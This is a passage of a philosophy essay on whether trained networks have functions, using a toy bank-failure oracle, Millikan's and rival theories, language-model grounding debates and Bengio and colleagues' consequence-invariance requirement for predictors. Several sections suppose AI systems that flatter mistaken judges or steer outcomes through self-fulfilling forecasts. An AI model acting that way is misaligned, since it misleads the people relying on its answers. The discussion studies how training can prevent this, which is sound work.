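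Networks provide a cleaner version, because a network's weights are just a list of numbers. Suppose developers train one oracle on bank records, and a program that fills in weights at random happens to produce the same list. Both networks return 0.4 for the journalist's bank and would agree about every other bank. On Millikan's theory, the trained network's answer is supposed to match the bank's risk, while the chance network's answer has no function. If someone had instead made the second network by copying the trained weights, it would have had the same functions as the first.

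Millikan accepts the corresponding result for an accidental double of a person. She argues that in the actual world, nothing so complex and well organised has ever arisen without the right history, so a thing's present abilities are a reliable sign of its functions. But they are only a sign, just as turning litmus paper red is a sign of acidity and not what makes something acidic.

The sign is very reliable for large networks. Even a network with only 1,000 weights of 16 bits each has 2 to the power 16,000 possible settings, so nobody will find the trained one by luck. The sign is less reliable for small models. A scorecard with three weights, each a whole number from 0 to 9, has only 1,000 possible settings, so a random draw will match a trained scorecard about once in 1,000 tries. But if someone draws repeatedly and keeps the scorecard that best fits the records, the process is no longer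 pure chance, and the result may well have a function.

Millikan also argues that the double has no purposes because nothing about it could be defective, as there is no standard its parts could fail to meet. This is harder to accept for the chance network. If it returns 0.9 where 0.1 is warranted, we can compute its Brier loss and say that it did badly. Millikan would have to reply that this standard comes from us and not from the network's past. That position is consistent, but the distinction would matter little to a depositor who relied on the figure.

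Millikan thinks people resist the result because they believe their own intentions are wholly present to their consciousness. Facts about evolution are not, so it seems that intentions cannot depend on them. This may explain some of the resistance in the case of Swampman, but it explains little in the case of networks, where people are bothered that the weights determine everything the network will ever return. Still, physically identical things can differ because of their pasts, as a banknote differs from a perfect forgery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many philosophers outside this debate also accept that two exact replicas could have thoughts about different things, because of differences in their surroundings or in what they have learned.

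The identical networks give the same answers whatever their histories, so anyone who could work out every answer from the weights would learn nothing more about the answers from a network's history. We can't do this, so knowing what a network was selected for helps us guess how it will answer questions that nobody has tried.

### A forward-looking rival

Those who want identical things to have identical functions can turn to Bigelow and Pargetter's (1987) paper, also called *Functions*. They propose that something has a biological function when it gives a creature a propensity to survive in its natural habitat. A propensity is a tendency that may never take effect, just as a fragile glass may never break. Most bees never use their stings, but a sting still has its function because of what it would do if used. On this view, a helpful new trait has a function from its first appearance, and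 so does Swampman's heart. Bigelow and Pargetter also imagine a world exactly like ours that came into existence by chance five minutes ago, and they think some things in it would have functions.

Bigelow and Pargetter's main argument starts from biologists' claim that a trait has lasted because it serves a function. If having a function just means having lasted because of some effect, this claim seems to explain nothing. They compare the old complaint that "the survival of the fittest" is empty because the fittest are by definition those that survive. Treating fitness as a propensity answered that complaint, and they want to treat functions the same way. An etiological theorist can answer that hearts have lasted because they pumped, which is a good explanation, and that calling pumping their function records this fact.

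The propensity theory has trouble with the heart's sound. Doctors use the sound to find faults in the heart, so it now helps people survive and, by the theory's standard, should count as having a function. Bigelow and Pargetter admit that this seems wrong. They suggest that the theory could exclude effects like this one, because the sound is an unavoidable by-product that would be there whether or not it helped anyone. But that amendment looks rather like Wright's condition that a thing be there because of what it does.

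Malfunction is another difficulty for the theory, because a badly malformed heart gives its owner no propensity to survive, so it is hard to see how it could have the function of pumping. The theory also needs something to compare a trait with, since a propensity to survive better has to be better than something. Arguing against a different theory in *Biofunctions*, Millikan asks whether keeping our clothes on is a function of our shoulders, and points out that there is no definite answer to what we would have instead if we had no shoulders. Natural selection provides actual rivals to compare a trait with.

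For artefacts, Bigelow and Pargetter favour a wider version of their theory, on which a thing's function is the effect that gives it a propensity to be selected. The trained network and the chance network then have the same functions, provided that people use them in the same setting. Suppose developers train an oracle only on old bank records, then sell it to a newspaper whose editor keeps whichever forecasting systems alarm the most readers. On the wider propensity theory, the oracle's answers might have the function of alarming readers from the first day, before the editor has chosen anything. On Millikan's theory, they could acquire that function only after alarming readers had helped to keep the oracle in use. The propensity theory may be the better guide to which systems the newspaper will use next year, but it does not help to explain why this oracle returned 0.4 rather than 0.6 on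 the first day, because readers' alarm had not yet influenced its weights.

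## Whether training a network is selection, and selection for what match

Gradient descent changes a single network that doesn't reproduce, whereas natural selection works on a population whose members do. So far we have only assumed that training can give a network functions. That depends on the theory of function and on exactly what happens in a training step.

### One update step

Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, writes the step as

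s → s − η∇L

Here s is the list of weights, L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient and η is the learning rate. Each new weight is the old weight minus η times the slope of the loss with respect to that weight.

Consider a bank oracle small enough to work through by hand. It has three inputs, each of which is 1 for yes and 0 for no: whether the bank is short of capital, whether its lending has grown very fast, and whether it has a foreign owner. To get its answer, the oracle adds up the weights of the inputs that are 1. One bank in the records was short of capital and had lent fast, but had no foreign owner. With starting weights of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, the oracle returns 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. The bank failed, so the Brier loss is 0.36 and the slope with respect to the answer is −1.2. Multiplying this slope by each input gives the slope for each weight. With a learning rate of 0.1, the step is:

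| Weight on | Before | Slope | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short of capital | 0.30 | −1.2 | 0.42 |
| Fast lending | 0.10 | −1.2 | 0.22 |
| Foreign owner | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |

The oracle would now return 0.64 for the same bank, with a loss of about 0.13.

The weight on foreign owners stays the same because it did not contribute to the answer. The other two change because the answer was too low. If they had produced an answer of 0.95, each would have moved by only 0.01. So the step changes weights very little when they give nearly right answers, and more when they give bad ones. The program uses the answer of 0.4 to calculate the slopes and then discards it.

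### Retention without breeding

Training alone is probably not enough for selection on theories that require reproduction. It comes close to copying in Millikan's sense, because the weights after a step depend on the weights before it. If the capital weight had started at 0.35 instead of 0.30, it would have ended at 0.46 instead of 0.42, so most of the difference carries over. But each setting of the weights has exactly one successor, however well or badly it performs, so no setting leaves more copies than another. Developers may later copy one setting in preference to others, for example by installing one of ten checkpoints on a thousand servers and deleting the rest. If they chose that checkpoint for its accuracy, its copies could have the function of returning accurate figures, even on theories that require reproduction.

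In *A generalized selected effects theory of function*, Garson (2016) drops this requirement by defining a trait's function as the activity that helped its bearer out-reproduce or outlast others within a population. In *Functions and Populations*, Garson (2024) takes a population to be a collection of individuals that affect each other's chances of lasting or reproducing. This excludes small rocks that stay in a stream because larger rocks rest on them, as long as no small rock's survival affects the others.

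It is less clear whether a single network contains a population. Its weights do affect one another. If the weight on fast lending had started at 0.6, the oracle would have returned 0.9, and the step would have raised the capital weight by 0.02 instead of 0.12. An input that already accounts for the failures leaves less error for the other inputs to reduce, which is a little like one plant shading another. However, no weight dies; it only becomes stronger or weaker.

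One could instead count patterns of weights as the individuals. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) describes gradient descent as a selective force that strengthens weight patterns when they reduce the error and weakens the rest. A large network with random starting weights contains many faint patterns, and training strengthens some at the expense of others. Garson's theory fits this description fairly well, although patterns can share weights, and it is hard to say where one ends and another begins.

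Arthur's account of selection doesn't require a population. One example is a combination lock with 23 wheels of letters that opens on a single phrase. Spinning every wheel at random once a second would take about 10²⁵ years to open it. If each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter, opening it takes about ten minutes, though there is only one lock and nobody copies it. Arthur calls such a process cumulative selection and gives it three conditions: the system's features vary, some states last longer than others, and a state tends to last about as long as the states just before it. Gradient descent meets these conditions because the slopes, and so the changes, are generally small when the weights are close to the best setting.

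This shows that a single network can accumulate improvements, but its weights can also last without doing anything good. A network can get stuck where every slope is close to zero, so its weights barely change even though its answers are poor. To have a function, the weights have to last because of their effect on the error.

Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory, as Butlin reports it, includes this condition. Shea lists processes that can stabilise a feature because of its effects, with natural selection and learning from feedback as separate items, instead of looking for one formula that covers every function and excludes Boorse's leaking hose. A feature stabilised by either process has the function of producing those effects. Neither process produced the leak. Gradient descent seems to qualify as learning from feedback, since it preserves combinations of weights that have the right effects and modifies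 the others.

Shea lists these two processes because both build complex systems that bring about outcomes robustly, often by using representations. The leak does not build such systems. Butlin adds that learning methods themselves have functions, because they come from evolution or design.

Dretske's theory, which the rat and its lever illustrated, is more specific about what learning has to do. An internal state must correlate with some feature of the environment, and the system must learn, partly because of that correlation, to produce a certain output when it is in that state.

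Butlin shows that an image classifier meets the same conditions. AlexNet, a network from 2012, sorts images into 1,000 categories. During training, some pattern of activity comes to correlate with pictures of pandas, and because of this correlation, training tends to keep the weights that lead from the pattern to the answer "panda". Dretske might have resisted the example, since he wrote that nothing artificial could be a product of learning in the way that genuine intelligence requires, but the conditions themselves do not exclude AlexNet.

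The rat could already see the light before it learned to press the lever, so learning gave an existing state a new role. Gradient descent, by contrast, shapes the state and its connection to the output together. In a newly initialised bank oracle, some unit might respond very weakly to shortages of capital. Training would strengthen both that response and the unit's influence on the answer at the same time. The unit's correlation with shortages still helps to explain why it has that influence, so the difference does not seem to matter for function.

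### A calculation instead of a trial

A stronger reason for doubt is that gradient descent does not appear to try out variants. In natural selection, a variant has to exist before it can succeed or fail. In the worked step, the program calculated from the existing oracle that a higher capital weight would help, without first running the oracle with the new weight of 0.42. The new weight is there because of a calculation about what it would do, which makes it look more like an engineer's valve than like a trait that was kept because it had already succeeded.

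A milder version of this objection is that variation in selection should be random, whereas the gradient steers it. Arthur replies that breeders also control how their animals vary, and selective breeding still meets the usual conditions for selection. But this reply does not address the lack of trials, because a breeder's animals do live, and the breeder keeps the ones that turn out well.

The objection is weaker when training has more than one step. After the change, the capital weight of 0.42 helps produce the answer for the next bank in the records, and the error in that answer determines how far the weight moves next. Over thousands of steps, the network passes through thousands of settings that actually give answers, and those with large errors generally do not last. These rivals exist one after another instead of side by side. The final weights are there partly because earlier weights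 much like them gave answers with small errors, which is the kind of history an etiological theory needs.

A program could also find the slopes by trial. It could raise the capital weight from 0.30 to 0.31 and run the oracle again. The loss would fall from 0.36 to about 0.348, which implies a slope of roughly −1.2. Doing this for every weight would be slower but would produce almost the same network, so it would be odd if only the slower program produced functions.

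An etiological theorist already accepts that a trained network and an identical one produced by chance differ in function, and so should not put too much weight on this oddity. But past errors explain the weights under both of these programs, and they have no connection with the chance network's weights. Anyone who still denies that gradient descent is selection can appeal instead to the derived functions that a network could get from its copied training software.

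### Weights, features, dispositions and answers

Saying that "the network" has a function leaves open which part of it has one. On the theories that count learning, the main candidates come out as follows:

| Candidate | Example | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Single weight | 0.42 on shortage of capital | Direct, if it lasted because it reduced error |
| Internal feature | Activity that rises when capital is short | Direct, if training kept it for what it indicates |
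| Disposition | Returning higher figures for banks short of capital | Direct |
| Single answer | 0.4 for the journalist's bank | Derived |

Many individual weights may have no function. Suppose the weight on foreign owners started at a random value of 0.2, and no bank in the training records had a foreign owner. The weight would stay at 0.2 only because it never affected an output during training. If the journalist's bank had a foreign owner, the weight would still add 0.2 to the figure. An answer can therefore have the function of matching a bank's risk even though part of its value comes from a weight with no function.

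In a large network, a single weight also does little without the others, so an internal feature is often a better candidate. A feature here is a pattern of activity that correlates with something in the input, such as a shortage of capital. If training strengthened the feature's influence on the answer because the pattern correlated with bank failure, the feature has the direct function of indicating that shortage on Dretske's and Shea's theories. But training need not have kept a feature because of what it correlates with. For example, a unit might respond to banks with long names and have no influence on any answer.

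Training most clearly tests the network's disposition to return higher figures for banks short of capital. Each time the network exercises this disposition, the loss measures the result, and training keeps or changes the disposition accordingly. The answer for the journalist's bank has no such history, so its function has to come from the disposition that produced it.

### The frog's target

A disposition selected for matching has to match something, and a history of success can leave it unclear what. Philosophers' usual example is a frog. When a small dark thing moves across the frog's field of view, cells in its eye fire and it shoots out its tongue. In its ancestors' ponds, such things were mostly flies, and frogs that caught flies were more likely to survive and breed. But a frog will also snap at a pellet that an experimenter flicks past it. The eye's signal is then an error if it is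 supposed to match the presence of flies, but if it is supposed to match the presence of small dark moving things, it is correct and the frog is just unlucky.

The frog's history fits both descriptions, because the ancestral signals that led to meals occurred with both flies and small dark things. Millikan asks what had to be true for the use of the signal to succeed. The tongue and stomach needed food, so the signal is supposed to match the presence of food. Neander, in later work, asks what the eye could respond to. It responded to size, darkness and movement, not nutrition, so the signal is supposed to match small dark moving things. Millikan's answer helps explain why frogs with this signal did well, while Neander's is more useful for judging whether a particular frog's eyes are working properly.

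For the bank oracle, the things its output might be selected to match include whether a bank becomes insolvent and whether a regulator records it as failed. Suppose that 100 banks with similar accounts all became insolvent. Regulators closed 60 of them and merged the other 40 with healthy banks, but recorded only the 60 as failures. An oracle that returned 1 for all of them would be right about insolvency, but its average loss would be 0.40. Returning 0.6 would reduce this to 0.24. Training would therefore push the oracle towards matching recorded failures, whatever its developers meant by "fail".

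If the records contained no mergers, the two targets would be the same in every example, and the loss could not favour one over the other. The oracle's figure for the first insolvent bank to be merged would then depend on details of the network that no training example had tested. So we can partly settle what an oracle was selected to match by looking for training examples in which the candidate targets differ. This is easier than with frogs, because developers can keep all the training records, while there is no record of what flew past the frogs' ancestors.

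### What language models were selected to match

The labels in the bank records come from what happened to banks, whereas a language model learns from text and then, usually, from people's judgements of its replies. Philosophers disagree about whether this history can give the model functions that concern anything beyond the text and judgements.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that a language model's internal states can represent things in the world. On their account, a state represents something if it carries information about that thing and has a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying this information. Text carries such information indirectly, because people who deal with the world wrote it. Similarly, most of us can think about enriched uranium without ever having been near it. On the history of selection, they distinguish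 a model's proximate function, predicting the next piece of text, from any ultimate functions it performs by doing so.

Their clearest case is fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Suppose the judges pick the more truthful of two replies. Internal states that help the model give true replies will tend to last because they carry information about the facts. A fluent but false reply about a bank would then be a failure, however probable its wording. This holds even if the model is not especially accurate.

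Coelho Mollo and Millière make a more cautious claim about pre-training, the first stage, in which a model only predicts text. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a network trained on transcripts of Othello games. Although nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board, researchers found patterns of activity inside it that marked each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty". When they changed a square from "yours" to "mine" inside the network, its predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. Many sequences of moves lead to similar positions, so keeping track of the board is more efficient than memorising sequences. But games have unusually strict rules, and Coelho Mollo and Millière expect pre-training to have this result only in limited domains.

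The experiment matters because changing the square shows that Othello-GPT actually uses its pattern. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that a correspondence like the one between activity and board does not by itself give a model's states content about the world. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) adds that a model's functions must be directed at particular things in the world. A general function of being truthful might not be enough for an internal state to be about this bank's capital.

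*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML 2026, draws a different conclusion from the same kind of theory. It argues that the features of a pre-trained model represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards the beliefs people express in texts and in their judgements of replies. The paper holds that a system can understand things, for example, without having states directed at the world, so it does not claim that models are incompetent.

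The test used for the bank records supports part of this view. Suppose a bank broke the capital rules last year, but a judge wrongly believes that it complied. The model produces one reply that says the bank complied and another that says it did not. The judge marks the false reply as more truthful, and training makes replies like it more likely. Training therefore favours replies that match the judge's beliefs when those beliefs differ from the facts.

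Coelho Mollo and Millière could answer that such cases are only noise. Judges mostly believe what they do because of the facts, so over thousands of comparisons the facts explain which states last. They also think that once we treat theories of representation as scientific theories, worries about exactly what a state represents are misguided. But the difference affects what a model will say when judges tend to be wrong. The comparison with the frog doesn't help them much either. The judge's approval corresponds to the frog's food, and a model that agrees with a mistaken judge gets its full reward, while a frog that swallows a pellet gets no food from it.

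Some of the disagreement may come from considering different parts of the model. Othello-GPT's internal pattern could have the function of tracking the board, because tracking it helped to predict moves, while the network's output has the function of matching the transcript. If players had often miswritten a certain move, the loss would have favoured predicting the mistake, even though doing so still required tracking the position. Similarly, a chatbot could have features that are supposed to track a bank's capital, and replies that are supposed to match what judges would accept. Coelho Mollo and Millière then seem right about some internal features, and the ICML paper about the target of many replies. How far the two functions diverge depends on how the replies are judged. If the judges have to check each reply against the bank's accounts, a reply no longer earns a reward by agreeing with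 their prior beliefs.

Cojocariu (2023) raises a more basic objection in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*. (The journal issue is dated 2023, but the article responds to a 2025 version of Coelho Mollo and Millière's paper.) Cojocariu accepts that gradient descent is genuine selection but asks what standard it selects by. A frog whose eye misfires goes hungry, so the world that the eye is supposed to track also does the selecting. A language model is tested on whether its text is adequate. The judges know about the world, but the model learns only which texts satisfy them, so its connection with the world derives from theirs. Cojocariu also points out that the frog's signal stops when the fly leaves, whereas a fire that somebody once wrote about doesn't control a model's states in this way.

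Cojocariu imagines settlers who take a language model from Earth to Mars. Their use of "heavy", "outside" and "storm" changes as they adapt to weaker gravity and air they cannot breathe. The model keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air until somebody trains it on text from Mars. Cojocariu thinks this shows that the model's states follow text about a world and not the world itself.

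This is not convincing as an argument about function. A frog moved to a pond full of floating pellets would go on snapping at them, and an etiological theorist would say that its eye still had its old function in a place where that function was hard to perform. The model on Mars could be in the same position. Selection by somebody else's judgement also doesn't seem to rule out functions concerning the world. A farmer who breeds dogs to bark at strangers supplies the judgement, but the barking can still have the function of warning about strangers. Cojocariu could reply that the dog at least encounters strangers, while the model receives only text. That may matter a great deal for whether the model has experience or understanding of what it writes about, which is much of what Cojocariu means by grounding, but it matters less for what the model's answers were selected to match.

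Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that adding a body would not be enough. In a system called SayCan, a language model breaks spoken instructions into steps for a robot, but the robot's successes and failures never change the model, so they give it no new functions. In a 2026 post about their paper, they contrast this with newer robot models whose training includes images, movements and success at physical tasks. Some internal states in these systems last because they help the robot complete a task. The results of actions help to select these states, as they do for the frog, so Cojocariu's complaint that the model is only ever checked against text no longer applies.

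## What accuracy-only training selects for

The bank oracle was trained on old records of banks that had already failed or survived, so its answers could not affect those outcomes. This puts it at the opposite extreme from a robot model that learns from its own successes. To determine what function the oracle's training gives an answer, we need to distinguish the property that training selected for from any others that accompanied it.

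### Selection for and selection of

Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, explained this distinction in 1984 with a child's toy (quoted in the 2017 blog post *Is Hodges' model a selection machine?*). A closed cylinder contains a stack of discs with holes in them, and the holes get smaller towards the bottom. Balls of several sizes start at the top, and shaking the cylinder sends the smallest ones to the bottom. Balls of the same size happen to have the same colour, and the smallest are black. Sober thinks it is equally correct to say that the toy selected the black balls and that it selected the small ones. But it selected *for* smallness only, because the balls got through by being small.

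Artiga (2011), in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, sets out the usual counterfactual test for finding which property was causally responsible for selection. Suppose a toy lets only small balls reach the bottom, and the small balls in it are all black. A small ball of another colour would still have reached the bottom, whereas a large black one would not, so selection was for small size. Similarly, a polar bear's warm coat is also heavy, but selection was for warmth, since a heavy coat that let the cold in would not have helped the bear.

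The philosopher Jerry Fodor doubted that nature contains facts about which of two traits was selected for when the two always occur together. He argued that selection can be for one of them only if some mind chose between them or there are laws about which trait is fitter. Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, replies that there is selection for a trait when having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better. Fodor had accepted that the toy's mechanism determines what it sorts for, and Sober asks why mechanisms in nature could not do the same.

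Whoever is right about nature, training is like the toy in that its mechanism can be examined. The mechanism is a program, and anyone who has the code can find out which properties of an answer change the weights. But a gradient step alters the weights, while the toy leaves the balls unchanged. *From Toys to Games* argues against picturing natural selection as a filter, and that picture fits training no better. We can still ask which property of the answers caused the change in the weights.

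### The argument from fixed targets

Suppose developers train the bank oracle only on archived banks and choose a checkpoint only by its accuracy on other banks from the archive. The argument that this training gives the oracle's answers no function over readers has six steps.

1. An effect is a function of a thing only if earlier things of the same kind had that effect, and this helps to explain why the thing is there.
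2. The oracle's answers come from its weights, and the gradient steps and the choice of checkpoint explain the weights.
3. The steps and the choice depend only on the starting weights, the banks' accounts, the oracle's answers and the labels.
4. Every label records something that happened before the oracle answered, so no answer could have changed it.
5. Therefore nothing that earlier answers did to readers helps to explain the weights.
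6. Therefore the training did not give the oracle's answers the function of doing anything to readers.

A new answer inherits its functions from the network that produced it, so the conclusion also applies to the 0.4 figure for the journalist's bank.

To illustrate steps 3 and 4, suppose the oracle gives the same figure, q, to 100 archived banks with similar accounts, 40 of which failed. With the Brier loss, the slope for each bank is 2(q − y). If q starts at 0.5, the slope is −1 for each of the 40 failures and +1 for each of the 60 survivors, so the average is 0.2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step lowers q to 0.48. The average slope is always 2(q − 0.4), so each step removes a fifth of the remaining distance to 0.4. After ten steps q is about 0.411, and after twenty it is about 0.401.

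Suppose that an employee posts these provisional figures online as they appear. In one history nobody reads them, and in another they set off a run on a bank that is open today. The archive is the same in both histories, so the figure goes from 0.5 to 0.48 to 0.464 in both, and the final oracles are identical. Replacing the run with any other effect, good or bad, would not change the weights. Even if a figure of 0.6 would frighten depositors more, the training would not favour it, because the average slope at 0.6 is 0.4 and the next step would lower the figure.

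Step 2 needs the most care, because developers also decide which records to use, when to stop training and whether to start again. If they stopped at 0.464 because the employee's posts had caused a run, an effect on readers would help to explain the final weights. Accuracy-only training therefore has to exclude decisions based on effects on readers, as well as scores based on them. Selection could also occur among companies, if those whose oracles caused runs tended to go out of business, but the six steps cover only training within one company.

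The oracle's answers could still cause harm. Someone who needs black balls can rely on the toy to supply them, and a speculator who wants depositors to leave weak banks may be able to rely on accurate forecasts to drive them away.

The figures need not be impartial, either. In *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview of LawZero's project, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues hold that a classifier has a preference if its training artificially gives one class double weight. Doubling the weight on failures among the 100 banks would move the best single figure from 0.4 to 80/140, or about 0.57, so the oracle would overstate the risk of every such bank. But the gradient steps would still not depend on what readers did. If an archivist had accidentally lost the records of 30 survivors, the best figure would be the same, since 40 of the remaining 70 banks failed. The developers may have doubled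 the weight to frighten depositors, but that purpose is in their plans, not in anything the training responded to. So a preference in this sense need not be a function that concerns effects.

### Whether accuracy is an effect

It is unclear whether training that selects for accuracy makes accuracy the function of the oracle's answers, though that seems natural. Accuracy may not satisfy Wright's clause (b), which requires a function to be a consequence of the thing that has it, because matching is a relation to the bank and not a consequence of the figure. If accuracy fails clause (b), an answer from accuracy-only training has no function at all.

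This objection does not undermine the six steps, since an answer with no function has no function involving readers either. But if it were right, the theory could no longer explain error. A figure of 0.9 for a sound bank would be far from the truth without having failed at anything.

One reply is to count low training loss as the effect, since it helps explain why the weights that produced a matching figure lasted. But nobody computes a loss when the oracle answers the journalist, so even a perfect answer would fail to perform its function. Etiological theories allow for functions that things seldom perform, but it would be odd if no published answer ever performed its function. It would also be odd if a wildly wrong figure performed its function perfectly because a bug had given it a low loss. Millikan could say that the figure succeeded only by accident, because the Normal explanation of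 low losses is that earlier figures matched their labels.

We do not have to choose between saying that training selected for matching and saying that it selected for low loss, because if the program works correctly, a figure close to its label must have a low loss. Artiga discusses a similar problem that Goode and Griffiths raised. We can't use Sober's test to decide between selection for being red and selection for being coloured, because no ball can be red without being coloured. Artiga accepts this where one property entails the other, but not where neither does, as with a coat's being warm and its improving the bear's fitness. The test does apply to matching and alarming depositors, because a figure can do either without the other.

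A different reply assigns the function to the network instead of the answer. A key does not cause itself to fit a lock, but the machine that cut it produced a key that fits. Similarly, the network produces a figure that matches. Clause (b) then holds of the network, and clause (a) holds because the network's weights persisted by producing matching figures. Many theories of representation have this form. In Artiga's summary, an internal state represents a situation if the mechanism behind it has the function of producing that state in that situation. Artiga adds that other theories, including some of David Papineau's, assign the function to the representation itself.

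The reply that appeals to the network seems better because it works both during and after training and agrees with Millikan's treatment of the chameleon. It also keeps the theory's account of error.

The claim that the network is supposed to make its answers match is still ambiguous, because a network could in principle produce a match either by adjusting its figure to fit the bank or by changing the bank to fit the figure.

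### Fitting the map to the territory

Abram Demski, who works on the theory of AI alignment, discusses a similar ambiguity in a short post called *Teleosemantics!*. If a map fits a city, the city also fits the map, and each carries the same amount of information about the other. Yet the map is about the city and not the reverse. Demski's explanation is that somebody optimised the map to fit the city. We could improve the fit by redrawing the map or by rebuilding the streets, but the map is the part under selection. Demski takes this as a general theory of meaning, on which a symbol means whatever it "has been optimized to accurately reflect".

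The archived banks show this asymmetry. The slope 2(q − y) would be zero if q moved to y or if y moved to q, but a gradient step can only move q. No earlier version of the network got a low loss by changing what happened to a bank. Once the newspaper prints the oracle's figures, the oracle may change what happens to banks, but its training included no cases where doing so lowered the loss. The network therefore has the function of fitting its figures to what happens to banks, but not of influencing banks to match.

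Demski also distinguishes what a remark was optimised to reflect from what a listener can infer from it. Suppose you tell a friend that her hair is a mess because you noticed it. Your words mean that her hair is a mess, although she may wonder whether you dislike her. Likewise, a depositor may take a printed 0.4 as advice to withdraw money, but the archive training didn't shape the figure to give advice.

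Trained answers also fall short of Demski's standard that each claim should be optimised for its own truth. Demski suspects that optimising a set of claims together violates an ideal form of honesty. People do this when they simplify to present a coherent view, and a network does something similar all the time, because it uses the same weights to answer every question. The figure of 0.4 has the lowest average loss over the 100 banks, but it is exactly right for none of them, because each either failed or survived. An answer about one bank can therefore be wrong because the weights were also fitted to other banks. However, this compromise is between banks and takes no account of the effects on readers.

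Speakers who choose all their words for their consequences pose a harder problem for the theory. They would seemingly never optimise a statement for accuracy, so their statements would have no meaning of this kind. Demski does not accept this conclusion, because such speakers could cooperate and adopt accuracy as a dependable subgoal. However, Demski would like a more detailed account of how that works. The bank oracle does not raise this problem during training, because its training scores accuracy directly, whatever its developers hope to gain from accurate figures.

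### Consequence-invariance

Bengio and colleagues make the argument from fixed targets a requirement on training. Their Predictor takes a statement and some context and returns a probability. They train it towards the Bayesian posterior. To get this posterior, one gives every possible world a prior probability, discards the worlds that conflict with a fixed dataset, and rescales the probabilities of the rest. The training objective, J, is zero only if all the Predictor's answers equal the posterior.

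The informal part of the requirement bans any signal in the objective, the rule for updating the weights or the rule for choosing checkpoints that rewards, penalises, ranks or selects a Predictor because of the consequences of deploying its answers. The ban covers predicted and desired consequences as well as actual ones, so the bank oracle's developers could not avoid it by scoring figures on a simulation of frightened depositors. The objective may still include future events as things to predict.

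This ban concerns the contents of a training program. Bengio and colleagues also want a mathematical property they call consequence-invariance. Fornasiere and colleagues describe it informally as the requirement that the predictor and every update to it stay the same no matter which utility function, or scale of better and worse, one applies to the effects of its predictions.

#### Shuffling the future

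The formal definition uses shuffles. A shuffle, σ, maps each possible world to one with the same past, so that every event keeps its prior probability. Suppose the bank has ten equally likely futures, numbered 1 to 10, and fails in the first four. One shuffle exchanges futures 4 and 5. The event "1, 2, 3 or 4 happens" then becomes "1, 2, 3 or 5 happens", which also has probability 0.4. No shuffle can exchange failure with survival, because failure covers four futures and survival six.

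Write σQ for the predictor that answers each question as Q would answer the shuffled question. Bengio and colleagues then define invariance at three levels:

- A predictor Q is invariant if Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx) for every shuffle and every question about y in context x.
- An objective J is invariant if J(Q) = J(σQ).
- A training process is invariant if it is as likely to go from σQ to σQ′ as from Q to Q′.

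An invariant oracle must assign the same probability to both events about the bank's futures. That probability need not be 0.4, since a predictor that assigns 0.5 to every event is also invariant.

The Bayesian posterior, Pₙ, has the property as well. The proof is short. Let P₀ be the prior and D the dataset. Then:

Pₙ(σy | σx) = P₀(σy and σx and D) / P₀(σx and D)

= P₀(y and x and D) / P₀(x and D) = Pₙ(y | x)

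The first line only applies the definition of conditional probability. The dataset is in the past, so shuffling doesn't change D. The top and bottom of the fraction are therefore the shuffled versions of "y and x and D" and "x and D". Shuffles preserve prior probabilities, which gives the second line.

Bengio and colleagues argue less formally that an objective cannot be invariant if it rewards preferred outcomes. Suppose predictors A and B are equally accurate, but the objective J scores A higher because deploying it makes future 4 likelier than future 5. If we exchange the two futures, the shuffled version of B is better at bringing about future 4, so J should score it above the shuffled version of A. But an invariant objective gives each predictor the same score before and after the shuffle, so J would have to score A both above and below B, which is impossible.

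#### A random walk

Their main example is a marker on a number line that moves one place left or right at each step. The predictor states the probability of a move to the right, and if that number is between 1/4 and 3/4, it becomes the actual probability. Every forecast in that range makes itself correct, so accuracy alone does not determine which one the predictor gives, and a predictor could steer the marker without ever being wrong.

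Consequence-invariance removes some of this freedom. One shuffle reflects the whole future in a mirror, so that every move to the right becomes a move to the left and every forecast q becomes 1 − q. It preserves the prior if the prior treats all possible forecasts as equally likely. Let b(z) be the amount by which the predictor's probability of a move to the right exceeds one half when the marker is at z. Invariance then requires

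b(−z) = −b(z)

and so b(0) = 0. If the predictor pushes right at −3, it has to push left equally hard at 3.

A predictor that steered the marker towards 5 from any position would have to push it right at −3, 0 and 3. But invariance rules out any push at 0, and it means that a predictor that pushes right at −3 must push left at 3. So no invariant predictor steers this way.

Bengio and colleagues point out that the predictor can still steer the marker towards 0, because the mirror leaves 0 where it is. A predictor that pushed the marker away from 0 on both sides would also satisfy the equation. In a second example, they bend the line into a ring and add a random offset to the marker's position after deployment. The ring then has no special point like 0, so an invariant predictor cannot drive the marker towards any particular position. The protection depends on how many symmetries the situation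 has and whether the predictor's language can express them, which the paper does not analyse.

For the same reason, the formal property may have little bearing on a bank run. "The depositors run" and "the depositors stay" usually differ in probability, and much else in the world depends on which happens. The argument from archived labels does not require the two outcomes to be symmetric in these ways, so it applies to a bank run just as it does to a coin toss.

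#### The limits of the definition

Bengio and colleagues call invariant training a strong requirement that is hard to test or certify from a system's behaviour. Demonstrating a violation requires finding a shuffle that moves the relevant events. They believe developers could instead construct an objective that has the property by definition. They do not require the predictor itself to be invariant throughout training, because a network with random starting weights almost certainly is not, and an imperfect one can make lopsided errors.

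If the past already determines a future event, no shuffle can move it, so the definition does not constrain answers about it. The neutrality is also limited by the prior, because a prior that favours some futures over others leaves fewer shuffles available. Someone could choose the prior or the data so that honest answers had harmful effects, a possibility the paper sets aside.

The relation between the informal ban and the formal property is also open. The argument about predictors A and B suggests that an objective with the formal property satisfies the ban, at least in standard cases. The converse looks harder to establish. Training on archived banks contains no signal about consequences, yet a network's architecture may lead it to treat the words "north" and "south" differently. A gradient step for an old bank could then change the network's answers about a northern branch more than its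 answers about a southern one, even if the two had symmetrical futures. Such training would satisfy the ban but could still violate invariance.

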